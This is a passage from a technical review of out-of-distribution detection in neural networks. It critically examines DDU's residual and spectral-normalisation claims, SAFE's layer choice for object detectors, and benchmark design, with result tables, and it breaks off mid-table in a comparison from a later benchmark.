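DDU also makes two small changes to the residual network to increase its sensitivity. One is to the shortcut in blocks that halve the height and width of the feature map. The usual projection shortcut in these blocks is a 1×1 convolution with stride 2, which uses only the top-left position of each 2×2 patch. DDU uses average pooling instead, so all four positions affect the result.

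For a patch with the values 1, 5, 3 and 7, a strided convolution with weight 1 outputs 1, and average pooling outputs 4. If the 7 becomes 11, the convolution still outputs 1, while the average rises to 5. If instead the 5 becomes 6 and the 3 becomes 2, neither output changes. Both shortcuts turn four numbers into one, so pooling loses as many dimensions as the convolution does. But pooling has the advantage of keeping the patch's average, and with it the coarse structure that Smith and colleagues consider important. The difference is smaller for the block as a whole, because the 3×3 convolutions in its learned part use all the positions.

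The second change replaces each ReLU with a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero. A leaky ReLU therefore keeps −1 and −3 distinct, mapping them to −0.01 and −0.03, but it shrinks the difference between them to a hundredth of its size.

Mukhoti and colleagues report that average pooling improved the uncertainty estimates without lowering accuracy. Their result tables do not show the effect of either change alone, so its size is unclear.

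Deep Deterministic Uncertainty sets the spectral normalisation coefficient to 3 in its digit experiments, which is too high for the block theorem to guarantee anything. The CVPR version nevertheless cites Smith and colleagues' paper as an analysis that "supports that spectral normalisation leads to bi-Lipschitzness", although that paper's first theorem rules this out for ordinary image classifiers.

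### Scores compared with DUQ, SNGP and ensembles

The main comparison uses a 28-layer Wide ResNet. The table gives the AUROC in per cent, averaged over 25 runs. Each column heading gives the training data first and the OOD data second.

| Method | CIFAR-10, house numbers | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet | CIFAR-100, house numbers | CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
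| Softmax entropy | 94.44 | 89.39 | 88.42 | 77.42 | 81.53 |
| DUQ | 93.71 | 85.92 | 86.83 | – | – |
| SNGP | 94.00 | 91.13 | 89.97 | 85.71 | 78.85 |
| DDU | 97.86 | 91.34 | 91.07 | 87.53 | 83.13 |
| Ensemble of five, entropy | 97.73 | 92.13 | 90.06 | 79.54 | 82.95 |
| Ensemble of five, disagreement | 97.18 | 91.33 | 90.90 | 77.00 | 82.82 |

DUQ did not converge on CIFAR-100. DDU scored higher than DUQ and SNGP in every test, although its lead over SNGP with CIFAR-100 as OOD data was only 0.21 percentage points. It also matched or beat the ensemble in all but that test. This is good evidence that a detector does not need the special output layers of DUQ and SNGP.

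It is weaker evidence that the features explain the scores. When Mukhoti and colleagues fitted their density to the features of an SNGP network trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 94.0% to 96.47% on house numbers but fell from 91.13% to 89.97% on CIFAR-100. The density therefore did not always make better use of the same features.

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty repeats the comparison with other architectures, including DenseNet-121. This network appends each layer's output to its input instead of adding the two, so an input x becomes the pair (x, g(x)). The pairs for two inputs x and y are at least as far apart as x and y themselves, whatever the function g is. This guarantee holds within a group of layers but not between groups, where the network reduces the number of channels and the size of the feature map.

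When trained on CIFAR-10, DDU with DenseNet-121 outscored the entropy of an ordinary DenseNet by 2.2 points on house numbers, 3.3 on CIFAR-100 and 2.7 on Tiny-ImageNet. With ResNet-50, a residual network, the gains were 1.0, 1.1 and 0.8. The density can therefore work without adding x to g(x).

### Clean digits, ambiguous digits and clothing

Ordinary benchmarks contain few ambiguous images, so they rarely punish a detector that confuses ambiguity with unfamiliarity. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore created Dirty-MNIST, which mixes MNIST digits with an equal number of ambiguous ones. They made the ambiguous digits by blending pairs of digits in a generative model. They then trained three networks on the mixture and used FashionMNIST as OOD data:

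| Network | AUROC of softmax entropy | AUROC of feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 84.23% | 71.41% |
| VGG-16 | 84.04% | 89.01% |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 83.01% | 99.91% |

LeNet is a small convolutional network from the 1990s, and VGG-16 is a deeper one with 16 layers. Neither has shortcuts. Entropy worked about equally well on all three networks, but feature density worked far better on the residual network. Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that feature density is reliable only if the network is sensitive and smooth.

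The experiment does not support a conclusion that strong. VGG-16 has no shortcuts, yet it beat LeNet by 17.6 points, more than the 10.9 points between VGG-16 and the residual network. Other differences between architectures can therefore matter at least as much as shortcuts. The comparison also lacks a ResNet-18 without spectral normalisation, so it can't separate the effect of normalisation from that of the shortcuts.

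Mukhoti and colleagues also argue that the residual network has no feature collapse because the densities of digits and clothing do not overlap. If a piece of clothing had the same features as a digit, it would also have the same density. The reasoning is sound, but it applies only to the images they tested. An AUROC of 99.91% means that about one in 1,100 pairs of a digit and a piece of clothing is in the wrong order, so the densities must overlap slightly. They acknowledge that overlap would not prove collapse, since different features can have the same density. The low scores of LeNet and VGG-16 therefore do not show that their features collapsed.

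The density was also useful for active learning, in which a model chooses the images that people label next. The pool held 60 ambiguous digits for every clean one. When DDU selected the images, the classifier reached 70% accuracy after 240 labels, but with softmax entropy it never exceeded about 50%. Selecting by entropy tends to pick ambiguous images, and the classifier learns little from them. Selecting by the density of VGG-16 also did much worse than DDU.

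On the two moons dataset, Mukhoti and colleagues compared two fully connected networks with four layers of 128 units. The one with shortcuts and spectral normalisation had a high density only near the training data, while the plain one did not. These networks are more alike than VGG-16 and a residual network because they have the same depth and width, but they differ in normalisation as well as shortcuts. In the SNGP tests on similar data, shortcuts without normalisation were not enough.

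### The ablation without spectral normalisation

For the comparison that later work cites, Mukhoti and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet and a VGG-16, each with and without spectral normalisation. They describe the Wide ResNet without normalisation as a test of sensitivity alone. The AUROCs in per cent, again averaged over 25 runs, were:

| Network | Spectral normalisation | Score | CIFAR-10, house numbers | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet | CIFAR-100, house numbers | CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet |
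|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | No | Entropy | 94.44 | 89.39 | 88.42 | 77.42 | 81.53 |
| Wide ResNet | No | Density | 96.08 | 90.94 | 90.62 | 87.54 | 78.13 |
| Wide ResNet | Yes | Entropy | 94.05 | 90.02 | 89.07 | 85.37 | 82.57 |
| Wide ResNet | Yes | Density | 97.86 | 91.34 | 91.07 | 87.53 | 83.13 |
| VGG-16 | No | Entropy | 85.76 | 82.48 | 83.07 | 76.73 | 76.43 |
| VGG-16 | No | Density | 89.25 | 86.55 | 86.78 | 75.65 | 74.32 |
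| VGG-16 | Yes | Entropy | 87.54 | 82.71 | 83.33 | 77.21 | 76.59 |
| VGG-16 | Yes | Density | 89.62 | 86.37 | 86.63 | 75.99 | 74.06 |

(The original tables mark VGG-16 as having residual connections. This must be a misprint, because the text says that it has none.)

On CIFAR-10, spectral normalisation raised the Wide ResNet's density score by 1.78, 0.40 and 0.45 points. Without normalisation, the scores of the Wide ResNet and VGG-16 differed by 6.83, 4.39 and 3.84 points. Mukhoti and colleagues infer that "sensitivity creates a bigger difference than smoothness" and call the effect of normalisation minimal. "Minimal" seems too dismissive for house numbers, where normalisation reduced the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 3.92% to 2.14%.

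Deep Deterministic Uncertainty makes only a tentative claim that shortcuts explain the scores, but states without hedging that they make a network sensitive. The sentence about sensitivity is a heading in the appendix, and the text below it says only that it "might be the residual connections" that improve detection. The main text says that shortcuts "can be a contributing factor" to good performance. The reason given in the preprint is that they "already make the model sensitive to changes in the input space", and the CVPR version drops only the word "already".

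The appendix justifies this assumption on the grounds that residual connections put a lower bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. But the Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which the network stretches distances between inputs, and sensitivity requires a lower bound on the smallest such factor.

### Shortcuts or a better network

The Wide ResNet and VGG-16 differ in much more than their shortcuts. The Wide ResNet has 28 layers and 640 features, and VGG-16 has 16 layers and 512 features. Without normalisation, the Wide ResNet was also more accurate, with 95.98% against 93.63% on CIFAR-10 and 80.26% against 73.48% on CIFAR-100. It may simply have learned more useful features.

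The entropy scores on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation. Without normalisation, the Wide ResNet beat VGG-16 by 8.68, 6.91 and 5.35 points when entropy was the score, larger margins than with the density. If shortcuts helped mainly by preserving distances, the density should gain more than entropy, because the density measures distance from the training data. Sensitivity could still have an effect, since feature collapse would harm entropy too.

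The density is also useful on VGG-16, which has no shortcuts. On CIFAR-10 without normalisation, it improved on entropy by 3.49, 4.07 and 3.71 points, compared with 1.64, 1.55 and 2.20 for the Wide ResNet. The gains were larger partly because VGG-16 had more room to improve. The density reduced the number of wrongly ordered pairs by 25%, 23% and 22% for VGG-16, and by 29%, 15% and 19% for the Wide ResNet. The improvements on VGG-16 would be surprising if most OOD images had collapsed onto the features of training images.

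Spectral normalisation improved the density in all three CIFAR-10 tests of the Wide ResNet but made almost no difference to VGG-16, where the changes were +0.37, −0.18 and −0.15 points. This pattern supports the bi-Lipschitz account. The block theorem needs both a shortcut and a limit on the learned part, so one would expect normalisation to help only in the residual network. However, Smith and colleagues found no improvement from spectral normalisation with a coefficient of 3 in their own residual networks.

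### Mixed results on CIFAR-100

In this ablation, the networks trained on CIFAR-100 provide the best evidence for shortcuts and also the clearest evidence that they are not enough. With house numbers as OOD data and no normalisation, the Wide ResNet's density scored 11.89 points higher than VGG-16's, while its entropy scored only 0.69 points higher. Density should gain more than entropy if shortcuts preserve useful distances.

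On Tiny-ImageNet, the density score of the Wide ResNet without spectral normalisation had an AUROC of 78.13%, compared with 81.53% for softmax entropy. A user who had dropped normalisation because of the CIFAR-10 results would therefore have done better with softmax entropy than with density. Normalisation, whether through smoothness or some other effect, raised the density score's AUROC by 5.00 points, more than the 3.81 points separating the Wide ResNet from VGG-16.

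Normalisation also raised the entropy score on house numbers from 77.42% to 85.37%, while the density score barely changed (87.54% without normalisation and 87.53% with it). Distance preservation does not easily explain this, because the entropy score does not measure distance. Normalisation helped a score of this kind in the SNGP experiments too.

These results are also harder to interpret because all the densities for CIFAR-100 depend on covariance matrices estimated from fewer images per class than there are features. The scores may therefore partly reflect how the implementation made those matrices invertible.

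### ImageNet-O and the two versions of the paper

The largest differences in density scores between residual networks and VGG-16 come from ImageNet. The OOD data were ImageNet-O, a set of photographs from other classes that its creators chose because they fool ordinary classifiers. The density scores changed considerably between the preprint and the CVPR version:

| Network | Accuracy | Density, preprint | Density, CVPR | Entropy, CVPR |
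|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 74.8% | 59.44% | 71.29% | 51.42% |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 76.75% | 63.15% | 73.12% | 52.71% |
| VGG-16 | 72.48% | 51.73% | 54.32% | 50.67% |

The preprint and the CVPR version report the same accuracies, so Mukhoti and colleagues probably changed the evaluation and not the networks. In the CVPR version, the density improved on entropy by 19.87 points with ResNet-50 but by only 3.65 with VGG-16. The two networks' accuracies differ by 2.3 points, so a general difference in quality is a less convincing explanation than on CIFAR-10. ResNet-50 also leads VGG-16 in the preprint, but by 7.71 points instead of 16.97.

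Still, the comparison with VGG-16 doesn't isolate the effect of shortcuts, because VGG-16 had neither shortcuts nor spectral normalisation, while DDU uses both. There is no density score for a ResNet-50 without spectral normalisation, which is the case that matters to anyone applying the method to an existing residual network.

### Measuring sensitivity directly

These comparisons measure how well a density separates two sets of images, not the network's sensitivity. The example of shared and separate covariance matrices shows that this separation can change by more than eight points while the network stays the same. DDU also uses only the last layer, so VGG-16 could score low even if its earlier layers still contain the differences.

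Mukhoti and colleagues' tests on corrupted CIFAR-10 images show that the scores can be far from a simple measure of how well a network preserves differences between inputs. Brightening a whole image is mostly a low-frequency change, the kind that should survive downsampling best. But with the Wide ResNet, the AUROC for brightness changes stayed below about two thirds for every method, even at the highest of five intensities. For random noise, which has much of its power in high frequencies, AUROC ranged from roughly 75% to nearly 100%. The training photographs already vary in brightness, so a brighter image may have features that differ from the original's but are still ordinary, and a sensitive network can therefore preserve the change without flagging it.

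A direct test would train two networks without spectral normalisation, identical except that only one has shortcuts. It would fit DDU's density to each network's features, then compare the distances between features and the detection scores. At moderate depth, the two networks can be almost equally accurate, as He and colleagues' 18-layer networks were, so a large difference in accuracy need not obscure what the shortcuts contribute.

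## SAFE: choosing residual layers in a trained object detector

DDU adds spectral normalisation, so its users have to control how the network is trained. Wilson and colleagues wanted to find OOD objects using object detectors already trained in the ordinary way. Their method, SAFE (sensitivity-aware features), monitors the features of four of the detector's dozens of layers. They expected shortcuts to keep these layers sensitive to changes in the input, and batch normalisation to make them react strongly to OOD inputs.

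SAFE did very well on the standard benchmark for this task, but later tests suggest that it often detects which dataset an image comes from rather than whether the object is unfamiliar.

### One score per detected object

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and assigns the box one of its known classes, even if the object belongs to none of them. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) shows a detector that labelled a giraffe as a horse with a confidence of 0.96.

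Most tests of SAFE use the detector Faster R-CNN. Its backbone, a residual network such as ResNet-50, turns the image into feature maps. Later layers combine maps of different resolutions, propose boxes and classify what is in them. SAFE leaves the whole detector unchanged and adds four steps:

1. Run the detector on an image and keep its boxes.
2. In the feature map of each chosen layer, cut out the region under each box and reduce it to one number per channel.
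3. Join the four resulting vectors into one long vector per object.
4. Feed this vector to a small network with three fully connected layers, which outputs a score between 0 and 1. A high score marks the object as OOD.

The small network needs examples of both kinds, but its users have no OOD objects to train it on. Wilson and colleagues therefore make a perturbed copy of each training image with the fast gradient sign method:

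x° = x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ),

where J is the detector's loss. Every colour value moves up or down by ε, in whichever direction increases the loss. With ε = 8, a value of 100 becomes 92 or 108, a change that is hard to see. The detector processes both copies, and SAFE takes the features under the boxes found on the clean one. The small network then learns to give clean objects a low score and perturbed objects a high one.

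So the small network is trained without any unfamiliar objects. It can flag them later only if they change the features in roughly the way the perturbation does.

### Two reasons for choosing these layers

Wilson and colleagues cite an appendix by Mukhoti and colleagues as showing that shortcuts make a network sensitive enough even if nothing limits how far it can stretch distances. The appendix compares the detection scores of a Wide ResNet and VGG-16 but does not measure sensitivity, so it supports only a weaker claim.

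Even if the claim were true of whole networks, it would give no reason to prefer the four residual layers to all the others. A network computes its final features from the output of each block in turn, so if two images have different final features, they must also have different features after every earlier block.

The second reason comes from work on image classifiers. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) found that batch normalisation can produce abnormally high activations on OOD images, because it uses means and variances estimated from ID data. Suppose a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on ID images. Batch normalisation subtracts 2 and divides by 1, which gives values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the channel has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3 on OOD images, the same step gives values with mean 3 and standard deviation 3, many of them far above anything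 that ID images produce.

To test this, *ReAct* compares the activations of OOD photographs when they are normalised with the ID statistics and when they are normalised with the photographs' own statistics. The ID statistics produced the abnormal values. However, a mismatch would make activations unusually small if a channel varied less than usual on the OOD images. The effect also does not seem to require batch normalisation. The detector in *ReAct* caps high activations, and this also improved detection in networks with group or weight normalisation, neither of which stores statistics from the training data.

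Wilson and colleagues combined the two arguments into the hypothesis that the best layers for OOD detection are "residual convolutions" followed directly by batch normalisation. ResNet-50 and RegNetX-4.0, the two backbones they tested, each have four such layers.

### Results on the VOS benchmark

*VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) provided both the benchmark and the strongest earlier method. VOS, short for virtual outlier synthesis, fits a Gaussian to the features of each class, with 1,000 samples per class, and draws artificial outliers from low-density regions. The detector then learns to distinguish these outliers from real objects, so VOS requires retraining.

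The benchmark has two ID datasets: PASCAL-VOC, which contains everyday photographs with 20 object classes, and BDD100K, which contains driving scenes. The OOD images are photographs from MS-COCO and OpenImages, excluding any that contain ID classes. Each confident detection counts as ID or OOD according to the image it comes from.

Wilson and colleagues report these results in per cent:

| ID data, OOD data | Backbone | AUROC, VOS | AUROC, SAFE | FPR95, VOS | FPR95, SAFE |
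|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC, OpenImages | ResNet-50 | 85.23 | 92.28 | 51.33 | 20.06 |
| PASCAL-VOC, OpenImages | RegNetX-4.0 | 87.59 | 94.38 | 48.33 | 17.69 |
| PASCAL-VOC, MS-COCO | ResNet-50 | 88.70 | 80.30 | 47.53 | 47.40 |
| PASCAL-VOC, MS-COCO | RegNetX-4.0 | 89.00 | 87.03 | 47.77 | 36.32 |
| BDD100K, OpenImages | ResNet-50 | 88.52 | 94.64 | 35.54 | 16.04 |
| BDD100K, OpenImages | RegNetX-4.0 | 92.13 | 95.97 | 27.24 | 13.98 |
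| BDD100K, MS-COCO | ResNet-50 | 86.87 | 88.96 | 44.27 | 32.56 |
| BDD100K, MS-COCO | RegNetX-4.0 | 89.08 | 93.91 | 36.61 | 21.69 |

The abstract highlights the second row, where FPR95 falls from 48.33% to 17.69%. The third row is much less favourable to SAFE. With ResNet-50, its AUROC on MS-COCO was 8.4 points below VOS's, and also below the 83.45% from the detector's own softmax confidence, which requires no added network.

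In that row, SAFE and VOS have almost the same FPR95, so they miss about the same share of OOD objects, but SAFE ranks the missed ones worse. Its AUROC implies that an OOD object it misses scores higher, on average, than only 58% to 64% of ID objects, compared with 76% to 82% for VOS and 50% for chance.

In their supplement, Wilson and colleagues apply SAFE to Deformable DETR, a detector that puts a transformer on top of a ResNet-50. With PASCAL-VOC as ID data, the AUROC was 96.73% on OpenImages but 78.88% on MS-COCO. Both sets contain photographs of objects outside PASCAL-VOC's 20 classes. Such a large gap is odd if the score mainly reflects how unfamiliar an object is.

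SAFE gained a slight advantage from using ε = 8, which Wilson and colleagues describe as the optimum from an experiment that measured detection on the benchmark's own OOD images. The advantage cannot be large, since every value between 4 and 8 worked well, and on BDD100K any value from 1 to 20 beat VOS. For RegNetX-4.0 they used ε = 1, which is outside the recommended range, and they show no comparison for that backbone.

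Lee and colleagues broadly reproduced the scores by running the published small networks on a ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN. With PASCAL-VOC as ID data, they measured an AUROC of 90.71% on OpenImages and 78.61% on MS-COCO. With BDD100K, the values were 95.28% and 92.02%, slightly better than in the original tests.

### Comparing sets of layers

To test their choice of layers, Wilson and colleagues trained the small network on features from other parts of the ResNet-50 detector, with PASCAL-VOC as ID data. The results, in per cent, are averages over five random seeds:

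| Layers | OpenImages, AUROC | OpenImages, FPR95 | MS-COCO, AUROC | MS-COCO, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 random layer | 75.31 | 69.21 | 68.09 | 82.63 |
| 4 random layers | 68.82 | 77.85 | 65.19 | 83.91 |
| 8 random layers | 71.75 | 67.21 | 65.40 | 78.28 |
| 16 random layers | 73.02 | 66.10 | 67.31 | 75.83 |
| 12 other residual layers | 91.33 | 24.82 | 81.87 | 48.45 |
| All 60 layers | 89.88 | 26.73 | 81.30 | 48.57 |
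| 4 SAFE layers | 92.28 | 20.06 | 80.30 | 47.40 |

The four SAFE layers were far better than four random ones. But their AUROC was only slightly higher than that of the 12 other residual layers on OpenImages, and on MS-COCO it was lower than that of both those 12 layers and all 60 layers. These differences are no larger than the standard deviation of SAFE's AUROC between seeds, which was 1.0 points on OpenImages and 2.4 on MS-COCO. SAFE's advantage is clearer only for FPR95 on OpenImages, where it was 4.76 points better than the other residual layers, with a standard deviation of 2.3.

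SAFE's small set of layers may also be easier to train on. The number of weights in the small network grows with the square of the number of features, so larger sets of layers require much larger networks. Wilson and colleagues mention the extra computation but do not test whether the larger networks need different training settings.

The SAFE paper attributes the poor results of the random subsets to weak layers, whose noise hides the signal from the good ones. This cannot be the full explanation, because the set of 60 layers also contains the weak ones and still reached 89.88%. Perhaps most random subsets included too few good layers for the small network to identify them.

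Tests of single layers gave similar results. The SAFE layers were among the best and most others did badly, though there were exceptions, including a group of layers from the start of the second stage of the backbone to the start of the third. In most blocks, the last convolution worked best. Wilson and colleagues argue that nobody could have chosen the other good layers in advance, whereas their rule picks its four without OOD data. The rule has some support as a practical guide, because when they trained the small network on random noise instead of adversarial perturbations, the SAFE layers stayed among the best while many of the other good layers got worse.

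### The four layers are probably projection shortcuts

Wilson and colleagues' description of a "residual convolution" fits the projection shortcuts, though they do not define the term exactly. ResNet-50 has 16 blocks in four stages. The first block of each stage changes the number of channels, so its shortcut passes x through a 1×1 convolution with batch normalisation. The other 12 blocks have identity shortcuts, which contain no convolution. The architecture diagram for SAFE shows one chosen layer per stage, and the ablation includes 12 other residual layers. The next few arguments depend on the inference, from this evidence, that the chosen layers are the projection shortcuts.

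If this is right, the block theorem has little to do with SAFE. The theorem is about x + g(x), while these layers output Wx, before the block adds g(x). In the last three stages, the convolution also has stride 2 and ignores three quarters of the positions. Mukhoti and colleagues replaced this type of shortcut in DDU to make the network more sensitive.

The loss may matter little in practice, since neighbouring positions often hold similar values and SAFE pools over the whole box. But it makes these four layers a strange choice for finding the most sensitive part of the network. The 12 blocks with identity shortcuts are closer to what the theorem describes, and their features gave about the same detection scores.

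Wilson and colleagues argue that residual connections alone are not enough, because the first convolution of a block did not perform consistently well even though it receives the sum from the previous block. This comparison is more informative than they suggest, because in the first block of a stage, the shortcut convolution and the first convolution in g receive the same feature map, and both are 1×1 convolutions with batch normalisation. Anything earlier shortcuts preserve is available to both, so those shortcuts cannot explain a difference between them.

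The two convolutions differ in output width. In the second stage of ResNet-50, both receive 256 channels, but the shortcut outputs 512 and the first convolution in g outputs 128. The shortcut can therefore keep all 256 dimensions at each position it uses, while the first convolution in g has to lose at least half of them. The last convolution of each block is as wide as the shortcut, which may be why it was usually the best layer in its block.

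Width alone cannot explain why the four shortcuts did better than random layers. The shortcuts have 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels, a total of 3,840, while sixteen random layers have about 7,000 on average and did much worse. If width matters, it is probably because a wide layer keeps more of its own input, and combining several narrow layers does not recover what each one has lost. Reducing every layer's features to the same number of dimensions before training the small network could test this.

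Batch normalisation does not explain the difference either. It follows every convolution in the backbone, including the ones that did badly. The only convolutions in the comparison without it are in the feature pyramid, which combines maps of different resolutions, and these also differ from the SAFE layers in width and position. After training, batch normalisation only rescales and shifts each channel, which the first layer of the small network could also learn to do. It therefore cannot add information to the features, though it might make them easier to learn from.

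### What the perturbed images teach

The training task may explain SAFE's scores better than the choice of layers does. A clean image and its perturbed copy show the same objects in the same boxes, so recognising an unfamiliar object would not help the small network tell them apart. It has to detect a faint pattern that covers the whole image.

Photographs from different datasets can also differ in fine detail, for instance because of different cameras, image sizes or compression. A network that has learned to detect a change of 8 in each colour value may detect these differences too. ID and OOD images in the VOS benchmark always come from different datasets, so this would raise the score whether or not the network responds to the objects.

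The experiment with random noise does not rule this out. In the supplement, Wilson and colleagues replaced the adversarial perturbation with uniform noise. With ResNet-50 and PASCAL-VOC as ID data, the AUROC on OpenImages fell from 92.28% to 90.22%. In the other three tests, it fell by at most 0.6 points. They conclude that the SAFE layers also respond to changes that do not target the network. That seems right, but noise too alters fine detail everywhere and leaves the objects as they were, so the small network could still have learned to recognise unusual images.

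### Boxes without objects

Lee and colleagues tested directly whether SAFE needs an object. For each detection, they placed a box of the same size at a random position in the same image, where it overlapped no detected object. They then measured how well the score separated boxes in ID images from boxes in OOD images. A score that depends only on the object should have an AUROC of 50% on these empty boxes. The table gives the distance from 50 in percentage points:

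| ID data, OOD data | SAFE | VOS | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC, MS-COCO | 20.7 | 8.9 | 2.2 |
| PASCAL-VOC, OpenImages | 39.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| BDD100K, MS-COCO | 43.3 | 12.8 | 6.4 |
| BDD100K, OpenImages | 43.5 | 13.1 | 5.1 |

Lee and colleagues give the size of the departure but not its direction. If SAFE scores empty boxes higher in OOD images, as it does objects, its AUROC on empty boxes was 70.7%, 89.3%, 93.3% and 93.5%. On real detections it was 78.61%, 90.71%, 92.02% and 95.28%. SAFE would then separate the datasets almost as well on empty boxes as on boxes containing objects.

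Some of this may be harmless. The features inside a box also depend on the area around it, so an empty box may pick up traces of a nearby object. With BDD100K, a score that distinguishes roads from kitchens will also separate the two sets of images, and a warning about unusual surroundings might be useful in a car. But these explanations also apply to VOS, whose departures were much smaller.

In a second test, Lee and colleagues removed the difference between datasets by taking both the ID and OOD objects from MS-COCO. The ID objects were detections of the many MS-COCO objects that belong to PASCAL-VOC classes, such as cars and horses. SAFE's AUROC fell by 28.4 points, from near the 78.61% it had on the benchmark to about 50%, no better than chance. None of the other scores they tested changed by more than 3.4 points.

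This is the strongest evidence against the usual interpretation of SAFE's results, though it comes from a preprint that proposes a competing method, and the second test covers only one backbone and one pair of datasets. Someone should repeat that test with RegNetX-4.0, which did better on MS-COCO in the original tests. Even so, a method that detected unfamiliar objects should not lose almost all of its ability when the familiar objects come from a different set of photographs.

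When Lee and colleagues slightly shifted and resized the boxes, SAFE's AUROC changed by at most 0.2 points, while the AUROC of a Mahalanobis distance on features from the detector's classification layers fell by 8 to 16 points. This stability is useful because a detector never places its boxes perfectly. It is also what one would expect of a score that depends more on the image than on the object.

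This does not show that the four layers are insensitive. A network that preserves every difference between images also preserves differences in camera and compression, which the small network can use. If the training task led the small network to rely on the wrong differences, sensitive features may have contributed to the problem.

### Distances at different depths

Lee and colleagues also compared layers without training a small network. Their own method, PLUM, pools the features inside a box, scales them to length one and computes a Mahalanobis distance to the ID classes. Small boxes and boxes at the edge of the image can have large distances even when the object is familiar. PLUM therefore ranks each box only among ID boxes of similar size that also do, or do not, touch the edge. With PASCAL-VOC as ID data and a ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN, the AUROC in per cent was:

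| Features from | MS-COCO | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone, stage 1 | 80.4 | 93.3 |
| Backbone, stage 2 | 82.8 | 94.0 |
| Backbone, stage 3 | 86.1 | 93.4 |
| Backbone, stage 4 | 91.5 | 94.5 |
| Feature pyramid | 82.4 | 82.1 |
| First fully connected layer after the backbone | 60.7 | 59.7 |

The last stage beat the first by 11.1 points on MS-COCO but by only 1.2 on OpenImages. Early layers mostly respond to local patterns such as edges and textures, so the OpenImages photographs probably differ from those in PASCAL-VOC in these patterns. This would also explain why SAFE did so much better on OpenImages than on MS-COCO. PLUM also has this problem, since its AUROC on empty boxes was 23.5 points from 50 in the OpenImages test.

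The scores drop sharply for layers after the backbone. Lee and colleagues argue that these later layers serve only to recognise ID classes and so need not keep information that distinguishes other objects. Most of the methods that SAFE outperformed use these later layers. Part of SAFE's advantage may therefore come from using the backbone at all, regardless of which backbone layers it uses.

The backbone may also have learned features for objects outside the detector's classes. In the Deformable DETR tests, Wilson and colleagues used a ResNet-50 pretrained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, which include many kinds of object that PASCAL-VOC lacks. Features learned from these classes can make an object stand out even if the shortcuts preserve only what was useful for training. Testing a backbone trained from scratch on the ID data would show how much pretraining contributes.

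### Other detectors and other test sets

SAFE's rule for choosing layers did not carry over to LiDAR, which measures a scene with laser pulses and records it as a cloud of points. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues (2024) used a method that, like SAFE, trains a small network on the features of an unchanged detector. They found that layers chosen by SAFE's rule did significantly worse than later ones.

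They make their artificial outliers differently from SAFE, by stretching or shrinking a known object, such as a truck, separately along each axis. The scale factor is usually between 0.1 and 0.5 and sometimes between 1.5 and 3. The small network therefore learns to recognise objects with strange shapes in otherwise normal scenes. Later layers may suit this task better because they describe whole objects. The sensor and the detector also changed, so the result does not show which difference was responsible, but it is evidence against the idea that shortcuts and batch normalisation identify the best layers in general.

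Kösel and colleagues also object to the VOS benchmark counting every detection on an OOD image as OOD, because real scenes contain both familiar and unfamiliar objects. They instead used rare classes in the driving dataset nuScenes as OOD objects. Familiar and OOD objects then appear in the same scenes, recorded by the same sensor, so a method cannot succeed just by recognising which dataset an image came from.

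Lee and colleagues cite three analyses from 2025 by other researchers that found further problems with the benchmark. One removes objects whose meaning overlaps with the ID classes, one counts ID objects left in the OOD images by mistake, and one finds that VOS loses most of its lead over other methods when the ID objects also come from MS-COCO. The benchmark lowers the score of a detector that correctly accepts a leftover car in an OOD image and raises the score of one that rejects everything from an unfamiliar dataset.

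## Benchmarks that compare distance-preserving methods

The groups that developed DUQ, SNGP and DDU each tested their own method, using their own choice of network and settings. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu et al., 2022) reimplemented all three and compared them under common conditions. Two later benchmarks also varied the network. One removed the shortcuts from residual networks, and the other compared a network without shortcuts to a vision transformer, which has them.

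### Distance awareness and informative features

Postels and colleagues sort the methods by how they try to prevent feature collapse. DUQ, SNGP, DUE and DDU tie distances between features to distances between inputs, through a gradient penalty or spectral normalisation. The alternative is to keep information about the input in the features without choosing a distance:

- MIR adds a decoder that has to reconstruct the image from the features.
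- DCU uses contrastive learning, which trains the network to tell individual images apart as well as classes.
- PostNet fits a density to the features during training and rewards features that spread out.
- Invertible networks cannot lose information before the final classification step.

These methods don't rely on pixel distances, but they don't guarantee sensitivity. An invertible network can shrink the difference between two inputs to almost nothing, as x³ does near zero. A decoder might recover that difference from the features even if a detector that measures distances would miss it.

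DUQ, SNGP and DUE compute uncertainty from the class predictions, while DDU, MIR, DCU and PostNet compute it from a density over the features.

### Unfamiliar images and wrong predictions

Postels and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with each method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, five times each, and chose the settings with the lowest validation loss. Besides OOD detection, they tested the methods on familiar images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five strengths. Corruption doesn't change an image's class, but the network makes more mistakes. A useful uncertainty score should be higher for mistakes than for correct predictions.

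The benchmark tests calibration only by checking whether a method's uncertainty score ranks wrong predictions above correct ones. Calibration usually means that a classifier is right on 80% of the predictions to which it gives a probability of 80%, but most of these methods don't output their uncertainty as a probability. The last column of the table gives the AUROC for this ranking task, and the two columns before it give the AUROC for OOD detection. All values are percentages for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Monte Carlo dropout, one of the baselines, switches off random units and compares the predictions from several passes.

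| Method | Protection against collapse | House numbers as OOD | CIFAR-100 as OOD | Errors on clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | None | – | – | 78.2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | None | 88.5 | 82.0 | 86.6 |
| Ensemble | None | 93.7 | 75.8 | 85.0 |
| DUQ | Distance | 84.3 | 76.6 | 77.3 |
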